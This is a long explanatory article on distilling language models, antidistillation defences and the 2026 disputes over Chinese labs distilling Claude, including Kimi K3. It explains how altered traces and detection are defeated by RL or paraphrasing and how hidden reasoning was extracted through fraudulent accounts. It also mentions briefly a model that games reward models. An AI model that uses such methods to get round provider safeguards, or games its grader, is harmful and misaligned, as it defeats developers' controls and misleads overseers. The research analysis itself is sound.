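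Labs commonly use one model to grade another's answers. For part of Qwen3's RL, Alibaba gave an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a reference answer to each question and had it score the new model's attempts. This let Alibaba train on questions whose answers a simple program couldn't mark fairly. The stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and combined this grader with fixed rules and a reward model trained on human preferences. The stage raised Qwen3-32B's score on Alibaba's own test of tool use from 70.4 to 85.5 and its instruction-following score from 78.4 to 85.0. The model's results on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond fell by about half a point.

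Alibaba doesn't separate the grader's contribution from the rest of the training, and the grader was an older model that couldn't have passed on abilities it lacked. The result shows that a model's grades can help train behaviour, but not that a stronger teacher's grades can transfer its expertise.

A proprietary grader would add little in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer for free. It could matter more in fields where checking takes an expert. A distiller who can't tell a good research plan from a bad one could pay to have the grader judge each plan. The student would still have to produce a good plan sometimes for RL to reinforce, and it could learn to score higher without getting better, as DeepSeek's model did when it trained too long against reward models.

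### Merging a developer's own specialists

Developers train several specialists with RL, for example in mathematics, programming and tool use, and then use on-policy distillation to merge them into one model. This requires no outside teacher and has become common in 2026. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models built this way.

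The developer trains each specialist by running RL on a single field, starting from a common model. A general student then writes answers to prompts from all the fields, and the specialist for each prompt's field scores them token by token. The developer has all the weights, so it can compute all the probabilities, but it often needs only one per token. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists using only the probability that the relevant specialist gives to each token the student wrote, without grading final answers during the merger.

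Running RL on all fields at once would avoid the merger, but improving one field can set back another. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason to train specialists separately, and adds that training on one field after another makes the result depend on the order. Teams can also work on separate specialists in parallel. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one specialist for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Beam's developers could train and test the two independently before combining them.

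*MOPD* (2026) provides the clearest measurement. On a 30B Qwen3 model, merging by on-policy distillation closed 91–95% of the gap between the student and the relevant specialist in every field. The best of four alternatives, which included SFT on the specialists' finished answers, scored 5.5 points lower on a normalised scale. So even with ideal teachers, seeing only text lowered the score by at least that much.

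Training on text alone may lose little when the models are closely related. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), earlier work found that SFT on specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists have stayed close to the student. *MOPD* reports that teachers and student must share an origin for training to remain stable. A closed model from another company doesn't share the student's origin, and its customers don't get its probabilities either.

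Merging the specialists can still leave the student weaker in some fields. *Open-MOPD* (2026) sent every prompt to the right specialist and found that the student still fell short, much more in some fields than in others. Fields with long answers supply more tokens and so get a larger share of the training, whatever the number of prompts. The student can also lose abilities that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* notes that Nvidia dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for those areas.

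"Distillation" in a 2026 technical report may therefore refer to a lab copying its own models. When a lab merges specialist models this way, most of the capability comes from the RL that produced the specialists, which the lab has to run itself.

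## Distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and attempts to prevent it

After training a student on another company's text, a lab with its own tasks and graders would normally go on to reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek alternated between training on text and RL to build R1. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models by distillation followed by RL, and tested whether RL repairs the damage when a teacher's developer has altered the teacher's text to make it bad for training.

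### RL, distillation or both

The researchers, most of them at Oxford, took eight open base models and chose a set of mathematics problems for each. They trained one copy of each model on its problems with RL, using a program to check the final answers. They trained another copy by SFT on a teacher's solutions, one for each of the same problems. The teacher was a 14B Qwen model already trained with RL, or a 1.5B one for the smallest student. For the five smallest students, they also trained the distilled copy with RL. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and two harder sets, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

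| Base model | Before training | RL only | Distillation only | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.1 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 79.3 | 84.7 | not run |
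| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 64.7 | 36.6 | not run |

RL beat distillation on seven of the eight models, and distillation followed by RL gave the best average wherever the team tried it. Distilling first added 6 to 7 points to what RL alone achieved on the Llama and Gemma models, but at most 1.3 on the Qwen models. RL gains on Qwen2.5 models are hard to interpret, because earlier research found that their scores can rise even when the rewards are spurious.

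The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tended to write Python code and then make up the code's output. This often led to a correct answer, so RL reinforced it. The teacher's solutions contained no code, and distillation removed the behavior.

DeepSeek had found the opposite, with its distilled 32B model scoring far higher than its RL-trained one. Differences in the distillation data may explain much of this, since DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, while Javaheri and colleagues used only several thousand solutions from a much weaker teacher. DeepSeek's RL recipe may also have been poor. When Javaheri and colleagues tested a 32B Qwen model that another team had trained with a newer RL recipe, it averaged 93.6%, compared with 91.4% for DeepSeek's distilled model. But they capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of the distilled model's answers, since it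 had learned from examples averaging 5,355 tokens. The distilled model scored 90.2% on MATH-500 in their tests and 94.3% in DeepSeek's.

Whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better alone therefore seems to depend on the training recipe. The case for combining them is stronger, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both do so with their own models.

### Why distillation helps the RL that follows

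Javaheri and colleagues also measured pass@k for three of the small models, sampling 256 answers to each question. RL raised single-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at large k. The copies trained with both were the most accurate and sometimes also had a higher pass@k.

Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard, and a model solves each easy problem 40% of the time and each hard one 0.1% of the time. If RL raises the rate on easy problems to 90% but leaves the rate on hard ones at 0.1%, the model's accuracy is 45% and its average pass@128 is 56%. If distillation instead raises the rates to 60% and 5%, its accuracy is only 32.5%, but its average pass@128 is nearly 100%.

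The distilled model now starts RL, making 16 attempts at each problem. On a hard problem, it has a 56% chance of at least one success for RL to reinforce, while the original model would have had a 1.6% chance. Distillation only has to produce occasional successes, because RL can then train the model to succeed reliably.

The loss functions give a reason to expect this pattern. SFT reduces the forward divergence, which penalises the student heavily for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes. The student therefore spreads its probability over all the teacher's methods, including ones it can't yet carry out properly, and makes more mistakes. RL has no such penalty. To show why, Javaheri and colleagues imagine a perfect teacher that gives each answer x a probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β), where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reverse divergence between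 the student and this teacher is

KL(student ‖ perfect teacher) = −(1/β) · [E r(x) + β·H] + constant

Here E r(x) is the student's average reward, H is the entropy of its answers (how varied they are), and β sets the weight given to variety. RL with a bonus for variety maximises the expression in square brackets, so it also minimises the reverse divergence. That divergence depends mostly on the answers the student is likely to write, so a student with one good method is penalised little for never using another. RL can therefore fail to make a rare correct solution more common.

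Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of the pass@k results speculative. Distillation also doesn't always widen the range of problems a model can solve. It didn't for Kim and colleagues' habits-only student.

### Withholding the reasoning

Some defences change each answer before the customer sees it. Javaheri and colleagues call these response-level defences. The most common is to withhold the reasoning trace, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead return a summary, which gives the customer some idea of how the model reached its answer.

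Anthropic has gone further with its Fable 5 model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a company document, a smaller model also shortens much of the text that Fable 5 writes between tool calls. An agent explains a lot of its reasoning in this text, so a student model could learn from it even without the hidden trace.

Anthropic tested its defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its products. According to the blog, summaries of the reasoning clearly reduced the students' gains on agentic coding and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. The blog doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the biology tasks depended more on facts in the final answer, which the summaries leave in place. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

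That evaluation did not include RL after the fine-tuning. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, summarising the reasoning gave little protection once the student had been through RL.

### Choosing words that harm a student

A developer can also show customers the whole trace but alter it so that student models learn badly from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed the best-known way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A model can often choose among several next words that would work about equally well, and their method makes it favour those that would most harm a student trained on them.

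The developer doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in, called the proxy. It also picks a test on which it wants students to do badly. In principle, it could train the proxy on each possible next token and see whether the proxy's test results got worse, but this would be hopelessly slow. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Before the teacher writes anything, they work out g, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights θ raises its loss on the test fastest. They then keep a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. For each possible token v, they compare the two copies:

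Δ(v) = [log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ)] / ε

If Δ(v) is positive, making the proxy worse at the test makes it more likely to write v. The relationship also holds in reverse, so training the proxy to write v tends to make it worse at the test. The teacher then samples each token with a probability proportional to

exp[log p_T(v)/τ + λΔ(v)]

Here p_T is the teacher's usual probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would normally write "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40%, and Δ is −1 for "so" and +1 for "thus". With λ at 0.5 and τ at 1, the teacher writes "thus" 64% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the change, but a student that learns from thousands of such choices is consistently trained in the wrong direction.

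Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the proxy and a 3B Llama model as the student. The teacher could still solve 70% of problems when training on its text made the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's writing more random did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a developer can't choose which model the distiller trains.

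### The same defence after RL

Javaheri and colleagues tried antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Text the student trained on | Teacher's relative loss | Student before RL | Student after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Unaltered | 0% | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Low strength | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
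| Mild strength | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| High strength | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |

Before RL, the defence seemed to work. The student trained on mild-strength text gained less than half as much as the one trained on unaltered text. After RL, the students trained on low- and mild-strength text had caught up with the one trained on unaltered text. Only the high setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also reduced the teacher's accuracy by 86%, which makes the teacher useless to customers.

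This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the copy that had never seen any teacher text had also nearly caught up after RL. The student trained on unaltered text finished only 0.3 points ahead of the one trained with RL alone, so the defence had almost no benefit to remove. Results on the harder Minerva problems give the researchers' reading some support, since the students trained on unaltered, low-strength and mild-strength text all finished 2.3 to 2.5 points ahead of RL alone. But the earlier run with unaltered text and almost the same setup ended a point higher overall, at 41.6, so differences this small may be noise. In another of the team's experiments, Qwen2.5 students ended RL with the same results whether or not they had first trained on a teacher's text.

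Llama-3.2-3B is a better test because distillation does help it. It averaged 24.3% with RL alone and 27.9% when trained on unaltered teacher text before RL. When the text was altered at low and mild strength, it averaged only 22.3% and 21.4% after RL. RL did not repair the damage here, and the distiller would have done better with RL alone. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered text may simply have the same effect as a worse teacher. They accept that the defence can sometimes work, which the paper's title does not convey.

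A more convincing objection is that the defence makes the teacher less accurate. In the Llama experiment, two weaker settings of the defence had no effect on the student, even before RL. The defence started to hurt the student only when the teacher lost at least 10% of its accuracy, and few companies would accept that loss in a product they sell.

The researchers ran RL after distillation only on students of up to 3B parameters and only on mathematics, and none of the teachers was a frontier model. They argue, surely correctly, that a larger distiller would also use RL, but it is unknown how much a defence would still matter at that scale. The result also depends on having a grader. In a field where answers are hard to check, a distiller has much less feedback to train on, so a defence that leaves a student unreliable may have a more lasting effect.

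### More favourable results

Several other methods for altering reasoning traces have done well in their developers' own tests. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) observes that traces contain a lot of self-talk, which has little reasoning in it but is hard for students to predict. Its method rewords traces in a way meant to keep the information for human readers, and the paper reports worse results for students of up to 32B parameters, more than ten times the size of any that Javaheri and colleagues trained with RL. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) extends the evidence beyond mathematics to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, where its rewritten traces cut students' accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing.

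Two papers address practical weaknesses of antidistillation sampling. The method has to run the proxy while the teacher writes, which takes a lot of compute. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to the teacher beforehand, with a single setting that controls its strength. Altered traces can also look odd, and a distiller who notices can discard them or clean them up. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) limits how detectable the changes may be and still finds that students learn less.

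Rewording a teacher model's reasoning traces may not remove a defence against distillation. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which changes the style of the teacher's reasoning, found that student models still did badly on school mathematics after a paraphrasing program had reworded the traces. Javaheri and colleagues, however, expect rephrasing to defeat defences that rely on subtle patterns, as it often defeats watermarks in AI-written text.

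These results show that altered text can harm a student that trains on it passively, but a determined distiller would adapt. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam (2026) had the student give more weight to the most useful examples, and it recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than students had in the usual tests. Against this student, a defence that needs much less computation worked almost as well as the more demanding ones. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues more generally that a defence can hold under one set of assumptions about the distiller and fail under another, so a test that leaves those assumptions unstated can make the defence look stronger than it is.

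Javaheri and colleagues report that all the earlier evaluations they knew of stopped before RL. The favourable results may therefore overstate how well the defences work against a lab that can afford RL, though the Llama experiment gives some reason to think that part of the damage would last. The results are more relevant to a distiller who can afford little more than fine-tuning.

### Useful answers are useful training data

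All response-level defences trade usefulness for protection, because distillers and ordinary customers can ask for the same thing. A mathematician may ask a model for a proof she needs for her research, and a distiller may ask for the same proof to train a student model. If the developer removes steps, the proof becomes a worse training example, but the mathematician can't follow it. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that developers will give up much usefulness for protection, since customers can move to a competitor whose model is less well defended but easier to use. They think the trade-off makes more sense when a developer blocks a single dangerous field.

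Secretly altering answers also means that customers cannot be sure they are getting the model's best work. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request as distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told, according to a company statement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. A separate safeguard, aimed at people developing frontier language models, worked without telling the user. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic said it would make that safeguard visible too, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported. Telling customers when a weaker model has answered makes it harder to spoil a distiller's data, because the distiller can leave those answers out.

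### Looking across many requests

The mathematician and the distiller may send the same prompt, but the distiller will send thousands more like it. Batch-level defences look for such patterns across requests and accounts. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic has reported, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

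Limiting the volume of outputs a distiller can collect leaves ordinary customers' answers unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on this volume. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on coding, cyber or biology tasks. But the amount a distiller needs varies from about 1,000 traces for Muennighoff and colleagues' 32B student to around a million for Guha and colleagues' 7B students. Limits on volume should therefore hinder distillers with weak students more than those who already have a strong open model.

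Batch-level monitoring could also catch customers who use a closed model to grade their own student's answers, which withholding the reasoning doesn't prevent. Its main weakness is late detection. Javaheri and colleagues infer from public reports that developers mostly recognise these campaigns in hindsight, partly because the requests come from many accounts in different places. By then the distiller has the text, and closing the accounts doesn't remove it from the training set.

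## The 2026 distillation campaigns and the dispute over Kimi K3

Researchers who distil models in experiments usually publish what they trained on. The commercial labs accused of distilling closed models disclose much less and work on a far larger scale. Most public information about their distillation comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models they have targeted, and from the US government.

### What Anthropic reported

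Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, accused three Chinese labs in February 2026 of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot targeted those too, along with data analysis, computer vision and computer use. DeepSeek ran a much smaller but more varied campaign. It collected reasoning on many kinds of task, had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide rewards for RL, and had it answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

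The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning, answers to its own customers' requests |
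| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning, answers to its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grading, tasks with solutions and tests |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Coding sessions for SFT and RL, grading |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime and, again, MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought other people's saved conversations with Claude from data vendors. It gives no count for either company.

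Some of this goes beyond distillation in the usual sense. Zhipu had Claude write and test training tasks, and Alibaba used it to help develop RL environments and study model architectures. At the prices labs pay for RL tasks, 10,000 would cost $2 million to $20 million. A lab could save much of that money by having Claude write usable tasks, even if it never trained on Claude's answers. Its own model would still have to learn to solve the tasks. We don't know how good the tasks were, and a model's first drafts may need as much fixing as a contractor's.

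Exchanges and training examples are probably different units. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students, but if an exchange is one request and one response, an agent might use a hundred of them to fix one bug. At that rate, 151 million exchanges would amount to about 1.5 million tasks, close to the million or so prompts that Lambert gives as the usual size of an SFT set.

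Many exchanges may never have become training examples. Zhipu made more than 3 million over ten days in June, mostly to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic also claims that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the answers for training. The exchange counts are better evidence of how much the labs wanted Claude's outputs than of how much text their models learned from.

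Some labs obtained reasoning traces that Anthropic had meant to withhold, which matters more for the question of what API text can transfer. Anthropic says that most attempts to obtain them in one large test failed, but that the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Models trained on such traces are more like the models distilled from R1 than like models trained on what an ordinary API customer receives. If they learned a lot from Claude, that won't show that finished answers alone would have been enough.

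Anthropic can see the requests but not the training runs. It says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 with Claude's help, but doesn't measure how much any of them gained. It also competes with these companies and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In February, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits, because labs need chips to distil at scale and because progress that comes from distillation can be mistaken for proof that the limits have failed. None of this makes the counts wrong, but it is a reason to be more careful with Anthropic's conclusions about the effect of the requests.

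### The claim that distillation is the core

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. They wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese labs' strategy. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. In their view, this has shortened the labs' development times considerably and cut their costs.

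The scale and sophistication of the campaigns are weak evidence for the agencies' inference that distillation is the core. A lab may collect a great deal of text because it needs it, or because the text is cheap and saves some work. Billions of tokens is about what one SFT stage uses, as with the models distilled from R1, while pre-training takes trillions. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need something like training records, or a comparison between models trained with and without the text.

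The advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists 12 American models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, which could explain some of the entries but not all of them. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September. The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for others to build on.

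These errors make the list poor evidence about what went into the original R1, whose success made distillation a political issue. They don't rule out that DeepSeek trained on American models' text, and DeepSeek acknowledges that OpenAI models' answers got into V3's pre-training data.

The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data. It also leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated when it published the figure.

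China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "self-reliance" and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions.

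Evidence supports the ministry's point that distillation is common. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and he quotes Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. But anyone may download the models Nvidia used as teachers, so the comparison doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts and hidden reasoning. Lambert would call that conduct "jailbreaking or abuse" and reserve "distillation" for the training method.

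### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reported that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models tested. On 22 July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of having distilled Fable 5 to build K3, a claim specific enough to check against the dates involved. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

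Moonshot had already denied a similar claim on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business for corporate customers, spoke to reporters. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), published in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that he said K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that its gains came from original work on architecture. K3 could still have trained on some of Claude's answers without being a copy of Claude. Moonshot later denied the American accusations as well, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which retold a CNN story.

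Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). His count is too short, because Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, before access was suspended. The table compares these dates with K3's likely training stages, estimated by working back from its launch.

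| Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Not on sale | Anthropic reports 3.4 million exchanges between Moonshot and earlier Claude models |
| May | Not on sale | Pre-training probably finished or nearly so |
| 9 June | First goes on sale | SFT probably finished, RL probably under way |
| Later in June | Access suspended | RL probably continuing |
| 1 July | Access resumes | Last RL, merging and testing probably under way |
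| 16 July | On sale | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 27 July | On sale | Moonshot publishes the technical report, with the weights due by the same day |

Moonshot therefore had at most 37 days with Fable 5 before K3's launch, minus the suspension. It could hardly have pre-trained a model of K3's size in that time. Post-training is harder to rule out, because a lab can fine-tune on new text quickly. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model in 26 minutes, although they used 1,000 examples and a far smaller model than K3.

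*Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on the technical report, gives the order as SFT, then RL on nine specialist models, then on-policy distillation to merge them. To use Fable 5's text in the first stage, Moonshot would have had to collect it, fine-tune on it, train nine specialists, merge them and test the result, all within about five weeks. Moonshot's launch post suggests that a capable model already existed by then. It reports that, late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level code for its chips.

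Lambert concludes that Fable 5, as a teacher, "likely had no impact" on K3. According to the Bulgarian account in Dir.bg's *Разследване*, Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch much the same, though he too counted from 1 July.

Moonshot might still have used Fable 5 late in the process, for a last round of fine-tuning or to grade answers during RL. Lambert doubts it was used for grading, since grading by a model is unreliable and Fable 5 would be too expensive at that scale. The agencies and Lambert could both be right if Moonshot gathered a significant amount of Fable 5 text but added it to K3's training too late for it to make much difference.

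Anthropic's report gives the agencies little support on this point. It says that the campaigns Anthropic attributed to particular labs targeted Opus, the line of Claude models below Fable, and that only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's class or above. The details suggest that this case was Zhipu's abandoned attempt to learn cyber skills from Fable 5. The vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude went to Opus. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Moonshot may have acquired Fable 5's answers from somebody else. Still, Anthropic is best placed to know who used Fable 5, and it had every reason to report a large Moonshot campaign against that model.

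### Traces of Claude in K3

The timing argument applies only to Fable 5. Moonshot had many months to use text from earlier Claude models, and K3 shows signs of it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, describes a screenshot in which K3 identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sampled K3's answers and found that a notable share identified the model as Claude.

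Lambert explains this by saying that a model trained to predict another model's text learns which words often occur together, including the teacher's name. He thinks the habit is less likely to appear if the training data doesn't include the teacher's reasoning. If so, K3's answers are fairly good evidence that Claude's text, perhaps with its reasoning, was used to train K3.

They don't show which Claude model wrote the text, whether Moonshot collected it deliberately or picked it up from web pages and public datasets, or what K3 gained from it. As with the imitators of 2023, a copied style may be very weak evidence of copied skill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that officials find "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but according to Dir.bg, the Treasury did not explain what they were.

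K3's test results, as reported in Moonshot AI's launch post, give some idea of what training on Claude's text can't explain. If Moonshot learned mainly from Opus models, the strongest teacher available before Fable 5 was probably Opus 4.8.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 67.5 | 59.0 | 70.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software) | 81.2 | 66.7 | 86.6 |
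| SWE Marathon (software) | 42.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 49.8 | 53.3 |

K3 is well ahead of Opus 4.8 on two of the software tests. Students can beat their teachers slightly, as Dev3 did, but a lead of 14.5 points on FrontierSWE is hard to get by copying. Some of that lead must have come from K3's larger base model, its own RL or another teacher. On Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on expert knowledge, K3 is 6 points behind. RL on software tasks with automatic tests would produce roughly this pattern.

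The comparison has weaknesses. Moonshot ran K3 itself and took many of the other models' scores from public leaderboards, which sometimes used different agent software. The difference in software seems not to have mattered on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.3 with the leaderboard's software. Some of Fable 5's scores may also include answers by Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5 refuses a request.

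Another possible explanation for K3's strength is computing power. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, probably for training. If that is true, Moonshot had more computing power than outsiders assumed and less need to copy anyone. Moonshot also claims that changes to the architecture, data and training recipe made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2.

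Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, publicly attacked K3 because he thinks open-weight models reduce the returns on frontier research. But according to 李, he conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. OpenAI would gain if people believed that it could, so his concession is more persuasive than Moonshot's own denial.

### How much the starting point is worth

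The dispute over K3 is part of a wider disagreement. Lambert argues that text from another model mainly gives a lab a starting point in SFT, and that it matters less as the lab does more RL. Merging several specialist models adds more steps between that text and the final model. He adds that strong open-weight models can now provide such text too, so a lab could do without Claude or GPT.

K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), only mildly supports this account. Its abstract describes post-training in terms of RL on general, agentic and coding tasks, at several levels of reasoning effort, but a company accused of distillation would naturally emphasise RL.

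Lambert was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation now happens during RL and is becoming more important. Lambert dismissed the known cases of this as very small, which was true of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February. Anthropic's September figures are harder to dismiss because DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July, and Zhipu and Xiaomi both used Claude to grade answers. Anthropic doesn't report how many exchanges were for grading or whether the grades improved any model, so Lambert may still be right that the effect is small.

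The opposing argument is that companies wouldn't collect text on this scale if it were worthless. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and reports that its own distillation experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The labs' behaviour shows that they expected the text to be worth the effort, but not whether they needed it or only found it a useful shortcut.

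Part of the disagreement is about how to measure distillation's contribution. Suppose a lab's base model scores 20 on a test, SFT on Claude's text raises the score to 40, and RL raises it to 80. If each stage is credited with the points gained during it, distillation produced a third of the gain. But if the lab could have reached 75 by starting from an open model's text instead, Claude's text added only 5 points. If no other text was good enough, and RL without Claude's text would have stalled at 50 because the model produced too few correct answers to reinforce, Claude's text added 30 points. That is half of the gain, even though most of the improvement came during RL.

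Javaheri and colleagues saw mild versions of both outcomes in small models. Distilling before RL helped the Llama and Gemma models but hardly helped the Qwen ones. The leading Chinese labs have strong base models, their own RL tasks and several open teachers, so in mathematics and coding they are probably closer to the first outcome, in which losing Claude would set them back little. That fits Lambert's view better than the agencies'.

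This could be different in a field where one closed model is far ahead. Lambert gives the physics benchmark CritPt as an example. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, lists CritPt scores of 23.4% for K3 and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Any text Moonshot had gathered did not close that gap.

All sides have something at stake. Anthropic loses customers if K3 is nearly as good and much cheaper. The agencies belong to a government that treats AI as a contest with China. On the day they published their advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. The Chinese government wants its companies' work to look home-grown, and so does Moonshot, which might face legal trouble if it admitted otherwise. Strict rules against distillation could hurt Lambert's research, since he helped build the Allen Institute's Olmo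 models, which he openly describes as distilled from a mix of open and closed models.

### What governments have done

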